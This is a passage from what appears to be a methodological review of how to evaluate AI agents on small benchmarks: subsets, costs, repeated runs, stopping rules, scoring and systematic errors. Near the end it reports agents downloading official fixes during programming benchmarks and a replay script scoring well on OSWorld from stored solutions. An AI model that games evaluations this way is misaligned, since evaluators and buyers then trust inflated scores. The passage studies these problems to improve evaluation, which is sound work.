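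Rank correlations also depend heavily on how far apart the agents are. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) instead measures the smallest gap between two models' full-benchmark scores at which a subset ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. With ten anchor points, that gap was 6 points on both BIG-Bench Hard and GPQA, two sets of difficult questions. Yet the rank correlation (Kendall's τ, a stricter measure than Spearman's) was 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA. Models' scores ranged from 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard, so most pairs were far apart and easy to order, but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA.

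The scores of HAL's agents on SWE-bench Verified Mini are also widely spread, so a correlation of 0.92 across them is weak evidence that the subset orders the top five correctly. When Yauney and colleagues compared only models of similar size on 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, 51% of the pairs were too close for the subset to order reliably.

They also tested subsets on questions they had not used in the selection. Subsets chosen from a whole benchmark did almost as well on these as on the original questions, so the selection had not simply overfitted the original ones. But three of their four benchmarks had thousands of questions to choose from, and an agent benchmark with 50 tasks offers far less protection against overfitting.

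### Scores and costs from a filtered subset

An agent's score on middling tasks is not an estimate of its full score. Of the 48 tasks that Srinivasan and Menzies used from SWE-bench Verified Mini, 20 were hard, with pass rates below 30%, 27 were middling and one was easy. Suppose agent A solves 18 middling tasks, two hard ones and the easy one. It scores 67% on the middling tasks and 44% on all 48. Agent B solves the same tasks plus six more hard ones, and scores 56% on all 48. B's lead on the full set is just significant in an exact McNemar test (p = 0.031), but the two agents have identical results on the middling tasks.

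Ndzomga used regression to predict full scores from subset results and measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in full scores that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With the best selection method for each benchmark, R² was 0.90 when the test held out one agent at a time, but 0.65 when it held out a whole scaffold. The rank correlation fell only from 0.95 to 0.92. Choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates all four figures. Averaged over the methods, R² was 0.50 and the rank correlation was 0.87 when the test held out a whole scaffold.

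A new scaffold can raise or lower most agents' scores together, which makes score predictions inaccurate without changing the ranking much. On Online Mind2Web, score predictions for an unfamiliar scaffold were worse than guessing the average, although the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. Ndzomga therefore recommends reporting only ranks from a filtered subset, or predicted full-benchmark scores with intervals if someone needs a score.

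Filtering leads to underestimates of cost because agents spend more on tasks they fail. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, Srinivasan and Menzies found that an attempt at a hard task cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for a middling one. Estimates of a full run's cost from middling tasks alone were 20.4% too low on that benchmark and 16.6% too low on CORE-Bench Hard. Estimates from random tasks were only 1.5% and 6.7% too low.

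Running only the 27 tasks of middling difficulty costs the evaluator about $70 per agent, compared with $159 for all 48, so dropping 44% of the tasks saves 56% of the money. But a company that uses the cost of those 27 tasks to budget for its own bug reports will set aside too little, because it can't drop the hard ones. A separate random sample of tasks, used only to measure cost, brought the estimate for SWE-bench Verified Mini to within 1%.

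### When agents improve

The filter relies on past agents' pass rates, so the subset becomes outdated as agents improve. If new agents solve 95% of the tasks that used to have middling pass rates, each result carries less than a fifth of the information it used to. Tasks that nearly every past agent failed may now be the ones that separate the leading agents, but the filter has excluded them.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the rule held up well for three and a half months. The leaderboard started with 50 agents and gained 51 more, and predicting each new agent from earlier ones gave a rank correlation of 0.975. Ndzomga warns that a large jump in ability could make the subset obsolete much faster, and recommends running the full benchmark occasionally and choosing a new subset if the correlation falls below 0.75. That threshold is lenient, because if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.75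 means that more than a fifth of all pairs of agents are in the wrong order.

Methods that predict scores from earlier results have the same weakness. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, none of which was made for agents. Each method could use 50 questions per new model. In one test, the new models were a random quarter of all the models. The other test used results from the weaker half of the models to predict the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in points for five of the methods.

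| Method | New models similar to earlier ones | New models stronger than earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random questions, regression on earlier models | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Item response theory with anchor points | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random questions, corrected average | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was among the best methods for familiar kinds of models and among the worst for stronger ones. The plain average doesn't use earlier models, so its error hardly changed. The only method that beat it on average for stronger models was the corrected average, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from a technique called augmented inverse propensity weighting. It predicts the new model's result on every question, using earlier models as a guide, and then calculates

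score on the sample + (average prediction for all questions − average prediction for the sample).

If the sampled questions happen to be easy, their predicted scores are higher than average and the correction lowers the score. Poor predictions make the correction less useful but do not bias it much, because the same errors appear in both averages. With 200 questions instead of 50, the correction's advantage for stronger models nearly vanished.

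Yauney and colleagues found that random draws of about 250 or more questions were competitive with the other methods for ranking models. With fewer questions, anchor points in particular ranked models better than random draws did, but only when the models were several points apart. Most agent benchmarks have fewer than 250 tasks, which fits Ndzomga's finding that selection sometimes helps.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers 70 benchmarks, including ten for agents. On the agent benchmarks, scores from random subsets differed from the full scores by an average of 5.5 points when the subsets kept 10% of the tasks, 3.7 points at 20% and 1.8 points at 50%. These averages understate the error for small benchmarks. For an agent that scores 60%, the formula for random draws gives an average error of 1.8 points when half the tasks are kept from a benchmark of about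 460 tasks, but 5.6 points when the benchmark has only 50.

A few random subsets did much worse than average. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so an unusually easy subset inflates nearly all their scores, and averaging over more models doesn't remove the error. Ling and colleagues reduce this risk with BestRand, which first runs five models on a random pool of tasks four times the size of the intended subset. It then draws 128 candidate subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their scores on the whole pool. On agent benchmarks, this lowered the average error at a subset size of 20% from 3.7 points to 3.1. BestRand also beat random draws when the five models were older than the models under test, while the other methods that learned from past results did worse than random draws.

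BestRand takes little work if an evaluator already has task-level results for five agents. Otherwise, choosing ten tasks from a 50-task benchmark requires running five agents on 40 tasks each. Those 200 runs are as many as it takes to test four agents on the full benchmark. For an agent that scores 60%, the score on ten randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so even a noticeably better choice of ten would give only a rough idea of the full score.

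## How should a limited evaluation budget be spent?

An evaluation budget can pay for more tasks, more runs of the same tasks, or further testing of the most promising agents. The best use depends on how much a new task costs compared with another run of an existing one, and on whether the evaluator wants to measure a score, choose an agent, or show that one agent beats another.

### More tasks or more runs?

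If suitable tasks already exist, an evaluator who wants to estimate generalized accuracy should run the agent once on as many of them as possible. In Srinivasan and Menzies's data from SWE-bench Verified Mini, an attempt cost $3.31 on average, so $1,000 buys about 300 attempts. For an agent with a score of 60% and an ICC of 0.6, running 300 tasks once each gives a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 5.2 points for running 60 tasks five times each.

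Repeats become worthwhile when the evaluator has to pay for new tasks. Barber and Denain interviewed people who build or buy tasks for training AI agents, and several put the price of one task with its grader at $200 to $2,000. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best number of runs at such prices. If a task costs c_task to create and c_run to run once, N tasks with R runs each cost N · (c_task + R · c_run). The variance of the score is (B + W/R)/N, where B is the variance between tasks and W the variance between runs. Multiplying the two gives a term that grows with R, B · R · c_run, and one that shrinks, W · c_task/R. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

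R* = √( (1 − ICC)/ICC · c_task/c_run ).

If several agents will attempt the same tasks, c_run is the total cost of one attempt by every agent. The table shows the cost of reaching a standard error of 5 points when a task costs $500, an attempt costs $3.31, and every agent scores 60% with an ICC of 0.6.

| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Total cost, one agent | Total cost, ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
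| 1 | 96 | $48,300 | $51,200 |
| 2 | 77 | $39,000 | $43,600 |
| 3 | 71 | $36,200 | $42,600 |
| 5 | 66 | $34,100 | $43,900 |
| 10 | 62 | $33,100 | $51,500 |

Ten runs per task are cheapest when evaluating one agent. With ten agents, the cheapest number falls to three, though anything from two to five costs nearly the same. If the agents were as consistent as GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld, with an ICC of 0.93, one run per task would be cheapest for ten agents. Fewer runs are also needed when tasks are cheap to create. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of everyday computer tasks written with help from AI agents, an accepted task costs $35 to $40. At that price and an ICC of 0.6, one run per task is again cheapest for ten agents.

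Zhou and colleagues measured ICCs of 0.59 to 0.95 for models that solve programming problems in a single response rather than as agents. They conclude that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, which is where R* reaches 1. But the number of runs must be whole, and a second run lowers the total cost only when that ratio exceeds about 7. They also found that two or three runs on half of the problems were enough to estimate the ICC on the other half to within about 0.1, so a small pilot can provide the estimate needed to choose the design.

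Repeated runs are more useful when comparing two agents on the same tasks. In Miller's 198-question example, with his paired variance corrected, going from one run to ten cuts the minimum detectable difference from 12.8 points to 6.8.

Repeated runs also help show how precise a score is on a fixed set of tasks. With one run per task, an evaluator can't tell whether other runs would have given the same results. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, run each of 880 programming problems once and repeat a random 220 of them. If the repeats rarely disagree with the first runs, other runs couldn't have changed the score much. On recorded results from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, this gave intervals a median of 30.6% narrower than spreading the same 1,100 runs at random. The method suits large benchmarks. With 50 tasks and 12 repeats that all agree, a simpler interval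 from the same paper would still extend 17 points on each side of the score.

### Dropping weak agents early

An evaluator who only wants to find a good agent doesn't need a precise score for the bad ones. Successive halving spends little on each candidate at first and concentrates the money on those that do well:

1. Set the same spending limit for every remaining candidate.
2. Run each candidate on new tasks until it reaches the limit.
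3. Drop the half of the candidates with the lower scores.
4. Repeat with the survivors until one is left or the money runs out.

The limit is in dollars, so a cheap agent attempts more tasks than an expensive one.

Srinivasan and Menzies tested the method by replaying HAL's recorded results. The candidates were 34 full runs on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified Mini, and paying for every result would have cost $5,399.89. They imagined buyers with three different limits on the cost of using the chosen agent. A choice counted as correct if the agent was within the limit and its score did not differ significantly from that of the best agent within the limit. Successive halving chose correctly 80% of the time after spending $353.62. Reaching the same accuracy cost $755.98 when all the candidates ran on the same random tasks, and $942.20 with a method that learned from complete runs.

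$354 would pay for about three attempts per candidate if spread evenly, so the method makes its first eliminations on very little evidence. When the budget is tight, it can drop an expensive agent that has not attempted any tasks.

The replay also assumed that the evaluator knew the price of each attempt in advance. Without that knowledge, successive halving was cheapest on four of seven benchmarks instead of six, with a tie on the seventh. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, with a budget of 10% of the full cost, it overspent every time, though by only $3.04 on average.

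Finding the best agent is harder. Successive halving picked the top-scoring affordable agent 60.5% of the time at a quarter of the full cost, about $1,350. Its choices scored on average 1.4 points below the top score, a gap of less than one task. The top score on 48 tasks is partly luck, so some of the agents it picked instead may be better than the top scorer.

### Why a weak benchmark makes the target easy

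The 80% target accepts any affordable agent that the benchmark can't separate from the best one. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, with no limit on cost, five of the 34 agents qualify, including the leader. On SciCode, no pair of agents differs significantly, so every affordable choice counts as correct, and several methods reached the target at the smallest budget tested, about $25. Every affordable choice would also count as correct on a benchmark with only five tasks, because the exact McNemar test can't detect a significant difference with so few.

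*How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) treats unresolved pairs as failures instead. It measures the share of a benchmark's tasks needed to reach the same decisions between agents as the full set, while leaving at most a quarter of the comparisons unresolved. That share was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for τ-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks were not enough when any difference in score counted, because 27% of the comparisons remained unresolved. A claim that a method saves most of the evaluation cost is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

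### Is the expensive agent worth the money?

The $34.16 run on SWE-bench Verified Mini scored 14.6 points lower than the $170.78 run, but the difference is not significant after correction. A buyer who has to choose between them can't decide from the significance test alone.

The expensive agent costs $2.85 more per task. At the observed gap of seven tasks in 48, each additional solved bug costs about $19.50. With the illustrative 9-to-2 split of discordant tasks from earlier, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.4 to 27.6 percentage points, so an additional solved bug could cost from about $10 to about $700. If a solved bug is worth less than $10 to the company, the cheap agent is the better buy across the whole interval. If it is worth $100, the expensive agent is the better buy as long as its true lead is at least 3 points, which is likely but not certain. The observed lead is probably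 somewhat inflated because the agent ranked first among 34.

A company with thousands of bugs to fix can justify a larger test. If the true gap is 10 points and the agents disagree on 23% of tasks, detecting the gap with 80% power takes about 180 tasks. Running both agents on 180 bugs that the company's programmers have already fixed would cost about $770 at these prices. A company with good tests can also try the cheap agent first and send only the failures to the expensive one. In the 9-to-2 illustration, this would solve 35 of the 48 tasks for about $112, or roughly $3.20 per solved task, although the failures are likely to be harder and cost more than average.

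Buyers should check how a leaderboard calculates costs. Srinivasan and Menzies recalculated HAL's costs from each agent's token counts and found published figures up to 11.7 times too high, apparently because HAL had counted stored text twice. One run listed at $1,789.67 came to $180.13. This is probably the Claude Opus 4.1 run that seemed to cost twice as much as another run of the same agent, so the price difference may not reflect a change in set-up.

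Dong and colleagues recommend reporting cost separately from accuracy. When they combined the two in a single score on ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, changing the weight on cost from 0.5 to 2 reversed the order of 129 of 137 neighbouring pairs, so any such ranking mostly reflects the chosen weight.

### Stopping as soon as a difference appears

Evaluators often watch results come in and stop when one agent is clearly ahead. This practice, called optional stopping, produces false positives. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how often two equally good treatments appear to differ if researchers test at the 5% level each time they look. The rate is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred. Given enough looks, a false positive is certain. In *AV-AIVAT* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, continuously checking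 an ordinary confidence interval led to a false claim in 61% of 2,000 simulations, typically after 59 hands.

Group sequential trials solve this problem by setting a stricter threshold at each look. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes the three best-known sets of thresholds. Pocock's threshold is the same at every look, Peto's is 0.001 until the last look, and O'Brien and Fleming's starts extremely strict and relaxes. The table applies them to two agents on 50 tasks, with a look after every ten tasks. The figures in brackets give the number of discordant tasks needed to stop if all of them favour the same agent.

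| Tasks finished | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.016 (7) | 0.001 (11) | 0.000005 (19) |
| 20 | 0.016 (7) | 0.001 (11) | 0.0013 (11) |
| 30 | 0.016 (7) | 0.001 (11) | 0.008 (8) |
| 40 | 0.016 (7) | 0.001 (11) | 0.023 (7) |
| 50 | 0.016 (7) | 0.05 (6) | 0.041 (6) |

Under the Peto and O'Brien-Fleming rules, an evaluator cannot stop after ten tasks, but one who reaches the end needs six discordant tasks, the same number as without early looks. Pocock's rule makes early stopping easier but requires more discordant tasks at the end.

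The evaluator has to choose the rule in advance. Pocock illustrates his rule with a lymphoma trial in which tumours shrank in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and 31 of 59 on another. The final p-value was 0.039, which was not significant under Pocock's rule for five looks but would have been under O'Brien and Fleming's. The evaluator must also fix the number of looks in advance, although newer methods known as alpha-spending functions allow some freedom in when the looks happen.

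Evaluators can also stop early when a significant result has become unlikely. Suppose that after 40 of 50 tasks, each agent has solved two that the other failed. To reach significance, one agent would need to solve eight of the last ten while the other fails those eight, so there is little point in running them. Trialists call this stopping for futility. It doesn't raise the false-positive rate, but it lowers power. Ciolino and colleagues describe a stroke trial that stopped for futility after 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients.

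An evaluator who uses these rules should first put the tasks in random order. If all the Django tasks come first, an early look compares the agents on Django alone. The evaluator must also run the tasks in batches, which takes longer than running them all at once.

### Tests that allow any number of looks

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use a test that stays valid however often the evaluator looks. They developed it for robots, whose trials are slow and expensive. The evidence that A is better than B starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the evaluator multiplies it by

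1 + ξ · (A's score − B's score),

where ξ is a number from 0 to 1 that the evaluator sets before seeing the result. If A is no better than B, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop and declare A better as soon as it reaches 20.

With ξ = 0.5, each task that only A solves multiplies the evidence by 1.5 and each task that only B solves halves it. Reaching 20 takes eight wins for A without a loss, or ten wins with one loss. A one-sided exact test with a single look needs only five wins without a loss, so being able to look at any time reduces statistical power on small benchmarks.

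Snyder and colleagues applied such tests to recorded robot trials. With pass-or-fail results, early stopping reduced the number of trials by 16% to 25% on real robots and 25% to 35% in simulation, but only two of the five comparisons on real robots reached a decision within 50 trials per robot program. With partial credit for completed steps, four of the five did, and the reduction rose to about 45% on real robots and 70% in simulation.

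*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to whole rankings. Once the evaluator has enough evidence to order one pair, that pair's share of the 5% error allowance passes to the remaining pairs, much as in Holm's method, and the evaluator runs more trials on those. This took up to 50% fewer robot trials than other methods that control the family-wise error rate. Successive halving doesn't control this error rate, so it can find a promising agent but can't show that the agent beats the others.

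### Getting more from each task

Pass-or-fail grading gives the same result to a program that barely meets a speed requirement and one that is ten times faster. A graded score captures that difference, which can make a small benchmark more informative without extra runs.

Dong and colleagues show how much the choice of scoring can matter on ALE-Bench, which has 40 contests. Ranked by contest score, the top ten models form three tiers, although only two are certain with so few tasks. If a model passes a contest by matching the median human contestant, five models pass 39 of the 40 contests and the top ten form a single tier. Partial credit for results below the human median doesn't separate these models, because they are nearly always above it. Requiring a model to match the contest winner splits the newer models into two tiers but gives 89% of the older ones a score of zero.

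They propose a score that continues above the reference solution:

score = log(result/baseline) / log(reference/baseline), kept between 0 and 3.

Suppose the task is to speed up a program and the reference solution makes it twice as fast. An agent that also doubles the speed scores 1, one that makes the program four times as fast scores 2, and one that makes it at least eight times as fast scores 3. The upper limit stops a single very large speedup from dominating the average. A solution that doesn't work scores 0.

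The next table shows how many tiers Dong and colleagues found among the top ten models (all seven on SWE-fficiency) when they scored the same runs in different ways.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Pass or fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit above it too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contests) | 48% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster algorithms) | 71% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 36% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
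| MLE-bench (machine learning) | 11% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR's tasks (mostly software) | 4% | 3 | 3 | – |

Giving extra credit for beating the reference helped separate the models only on ALE-Bench and AlgoTune, where many runs beat it. On MLE-bench, pass-or-fail grading separated the models better, because a few extreme results made the graded scores noisier. How a benchmark averages its scores also matters. SWE-fficiency's official score is graded, but it puts all seven models in one tier. It uses a harmonic mean, which failed tasks dominate.

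Some pass-or-fail benchmarks already measure a useful quantity but report only whether it met a threshold. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 compare a number, such as a running time, with a threshold. They ran four models three times each on 13 of these tasks and recorded the numbers, which cost about $115. On one task, three of the models passed on every run, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two typically made it only 1.3 times faster. Across all 13 tasks the gain was small. The recorded numbers separated four of the six pairs of models, compared with three for the pass-or-fail results.

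Most agent tasks have no such number. Dong and colleagues found none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench. In one coding task, for example, Django must reject usernames that end in a line break. A fix either does this or doesn't, so an agent can't beat the reference solution.

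## Which errors do the intervals leave out?

A confidence interval allows for luck in the choice of tasks, the runs, or both. It leaves out systematic errors, which push a score in the same direction every time someone repeats the measurement. If a server with too little memory lowers an agent's score by 3 points, using 5,000 tasks instead of 50 will narrow the interval but leave the score 3 points too low.

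Suppose an agent's true success rate is 60% and a systematic error lowers its expected score to 57%. On 50 tasks, the usual 95% interval is wide enough to contain 60% about 93% of the time. That falls to 72% on 500 tasks and 1% on 5,000. Sources of such errors include faulty graders, the machines that run the benchmark, the scaffold, the mix of tasks, and solutions the agent has already seen.

### Memory limits, time limits and crashes

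Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each of its 89 tasks. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the company's system stopped any run that exceeded those amounts, even briefly. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of system errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability, and the scores didn't match the official leaderboard, whose system allows brief excesses.

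Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, under six settings that ranged from strict limits to none. It reports these results for three of them:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure error rate | Change in score from strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as recommended | 5.8% | – |
| Three times as much | 2.1% | within noise (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

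Tripling the limits prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut the error rate by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost 4, because agents could use methods that need a lot of memory. In one statistical model-fitting task, some language models install several large data-science packages, which can exhaust the memory before the agent writes any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A tight limit rewards methods that use few resources, while a loose one rewards agents that can exploit more, so neither gives the "correct" score.

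The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Over 227 tasks with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups are known to match. That threshold is sensible for infrastructure differences but far too small as an overall margin of error on a small benchmark. Its post compares infrastructure effects with binomial intervals of 1 to 2 points. At a score of 60%, intervals that narrow require at least 2,300 independent results, while one run on each of 89 tasks gives about ±10 points.

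Time and memory limits also affect scores. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 proprietary models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with and without its limits, five times each. Removing the limits raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 points. Most developers publish results with the limits in place, but the published results for Alibaba's Qwen models are without them. A table that copies developers' figures could therefore favour Qwen by several points.

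The connection to the model can have an even larger effect. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own API and a standard one, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that some companies hosting open models cut off responses early or return errors, which lowers a score if the evaluator counts these cases as failures.

### The same model in different scaffolds

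Liu and colleagues found that nine agents submitted to SWE-bench Verified, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet but with different scaffolds, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries, which use various models and scaffolds, span only 8.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the widest range of any model, partly because the range tends to grow with the number of scaffolds. Among models with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points, still far more than chance variation between runs would produce.

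The best scaffold also depends on the model. The scaffolds Agentless and EPAM AI/Run ranked in opposite orders with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, and the gap between them shifted by 15.1 points. Liu and colleagues tested nine such combinations of two scaffolds and two models. In six, the gap between the scaffolds differed significantly between the models after Holm's correction. Subtracting a fixed amount for each scaffold would therefore not produce a fair ranking of models.

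These data are observational because each team chose its own model and scaffold. A team with a good scaffold may also have spent more time tuning its prompts. Only 61 of the 134 entries identified a single model clearly enough for this analysis, and a scaffold's name can cover different versions of the software. Three entries that combined EPAM AI/Run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Some of the 29.8-point range in published scores for one model may have causes other than the scaffold.

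Controlled experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Four of the models attempted 445 scorable tasks from SWE-bench Verified, although one completed only 391 in all three scaffolds. Eight of the 12 differences between scaffolds had 90% intervals entirely within 5 points of zero. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across the four models, with an interval of −0.9 to 1.2.

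In one exception, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower with Qwen3.8-27B than the other two scaffolds did. In 34 of its runs, the model's response hit a length limit and OpenCode didn't prompt the model to continue, and 33 of those runs failed. In another exception, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on a separate set of the 45 hardest tasks (90% interval 7 to 23), but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

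*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three scaffolds on 50 tasks with two models and found gaps of 0 to 8 points. The interval for the 8-point gap ran from 0 to 18 points, so the experiment was too small to show whether scaffolds matter as little as Liu and Han found.

Several factors could explain why the leaderboard shows larger differences than these experiments. Its entries date back to 2023 and include early scaffolds, whereas Liu and Han compared three mature products. Epoch AI reports that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, although changing the scaffold still moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A scaffold's apparent effect can also depend partly on how well someone connected it to the benchmark. In one comparison that Liu and Han cite, the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with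 a complete one.

A scaffold's effect on scores can also depend on the time limit. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, tested OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, the benchmark's baseline scaffold. When the agents had up to 32 times as much time, most of the gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2's disadvantage was mainly speed, which matters much less when an agent can run overnight than when someone is waiting for an answer.

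### What a curated set of tasks can represent

A score also depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark contains. An evaluator can recalculate it for a different mix:

reweighted score = Σ over kinds of task (chosen weight × score on that kind).

Suppose a benchmark takes 25 of its 50 tasks from one project and five from each of five others. An agent that solves 80% of the tasks from the first project and 60% of the rest scores 70%. If all six projects count equally, it scores 63.3%. Both figures are correct, but they describe different populations of tasks. The second is less precise because the 25 tasks from the other five projects make up five sixths of the score instead of half. If the six projects are treated as fixed rather than as a sample, the standard error rises from 6.3 to 8.3 points.

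When Huang weighted the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified equally, the largest score change among the 134 entries was 12.0 points. With this weighting, only five of the 45 top-ten pairs discussed earlier differed clearly.

Huang labels 39 of the other pairs "underpowered" and one sensitive to the weighting. The "underpowered" label covers precisely measured gaps of 1 point as well as noisy gaps of 5, so more tasks would not settle every such pair. Huang's procedure also checks for imprecision before sensitivity to the weighting, so a pair with both problems is labeled underpowered. The weighting may therefore affect more pairs than the one labeled sensitive to it. Equal weights moved the estimated gap by at least 2 points in 31 of the 45 pairs.

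Huang also calculates how much the weights would have to change to erase an agent's lead. For example, if agent A leads B by 12 points on database tasks and trails by 4 on plotting tasks, it leads by 4 points on an even mix. The lead disappears when database tasks make up a quarter of the total. A company that doesn't know its exact mix of tasks can still judge whether database tasks make up more than a quarter of its work.

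Reweighting cannot help with kinds of work that the benchmark lacks. SWE-bench Verified contains only Python tasks from public projects, and Epoch AI warns that results on it may not carry over to closed-source code. Suppose 30% of a company's bug reports concern JavaScript, and an agent's true success rate on the other 70% is 60%. Its overall rate could be anywhere from 42%, if it fails every JavaScript task, to 72%, if it solves them all, and adding more Python tasks to the benchmark would not narrow that range.

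As NIST uses the term, generalized accuracy is accuracy on questions similar to those in the benchmark. For a curated benchmark, the selection rules are the clearest available guide to what counts as similar. The benchmark can represent other tasks that would have passed the same selection, if the chosen tasks are typical of them. To apply a score to its own work, a company needs evidence about how that work differs from the benchmark tasks, and the benchmark's interval does not provide it.

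### A script that never looks at the screen

An agent can also score well because it already has the solutions. An extreme case is the replay script of about one megabyte that D'Oro and colleagues ran on OSWorld. It blindly repeats recorded clicks and keystrokes, which works because OSWorld always starts each task from the same saved state. They also tried replay on MobileWorld, a set of phone tasks, and on DigiWorld, their own benchmark of 15 phone apps.

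| Benchmark | Source of the recordings | Model's score | Script's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

In a deterministic environment, the same actions from the same starting state always produce the same result. A recorded success will therefore succeed again, and the script solves a task whenever at least one of the k original runs did. If those runs are independent and each has probability pᵢ of solving task i, the chance of having a success to replay is

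1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five runs, so a script built from five runs has the same chance of solving it. The chance of at least one success in k runs, averaged over the tasks, is pass@k. With enough recordings, the script would solve every task that the model has any chance of solving.

The script's half-point lead on OSWorld is negligible, but its score shows that an agent can match a leading model there without seeing anything. A binomial interval for the script's 71.1% score on OSWorld's 369 tasks runs from about 66% to 76%. That interval is useless for estimating how well the script would do on new tasks, because it has no recordings for them. The formula assumes that the tested tasks are fresh draws from a wider class, which isn't true of tasks whose solutions the script has stored.

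DigiWorld varies the data, the visual design and the starting screen, so recorded clicks land in the wrong places when replayed. The exceptions are simple tasks such as logging out, where the right button doesn't move.

The experiment shows that memorisation by Claude Opus 4.6 would go undetected on OSWorld, not that it happened. Programming benchmarks provide more direct evidence of agents finding existing solutions. Liu and Han discarded their early runs with web access because the agent had downloaded the official fix in 71% of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Gupta and colleagues found that the public version of SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, included later project history containing the fixes, which inflated the affected models' scores by up to 6.9 points.

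Evidence of memorisation in training is mixed. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which models given only a bug report named the faulty file 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on unfamiliar projects. In their own data, they found no clear tendency for the top ten agents to do better on older tasks, which have had more time to enter training data. Age is only a rough guide to exposure, so this doesn't rule memorisation out.

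### Which errors cancel in a paired comparison?

When two agents attempt the same tasks, the observed gap is, on average,

true gap + (A's systematic error − B's systematic error).

An error that changes both scores by the same amount cancels out of the difference between them. The next table lists the size of each error and when it would cancel out.

| Source of error | Measured size | When it cancels |
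|---|---|---|
| Resource limits | 1.5 points on SWE-bench, 6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Both agents run under the same limits and lose equally from them |
| Scaffold | Mostly within 5 points in one controlled study, up to 29.8 across published entries | Both models use the same scaffold and it suits them equally |
| Mix of tasks | Up to 12 points | The gap between the agents is the same on every kind of task |
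| Solutions already available | Up to 6.9 points on SWE-bench Pro, nearly the whole score for a replay script | Both agents benefit equally from the solutions |

Random crashes come closest to cancelling out when two agents are compared. Suppose the agents would score 60% and 50%, but crashes ruin 5.8% of each agent's runs. The scores fall to 56.5% and 47.1%, and the gap shrinks only from 10 points to 9.4. If only the weaker agent runs on machines that crash at this rate, the gap grows to 12.9 points. An exact McNemar test would count the extra failures as evidence against that agent, and adding tasks would make the exaggerated gap look more convincing.

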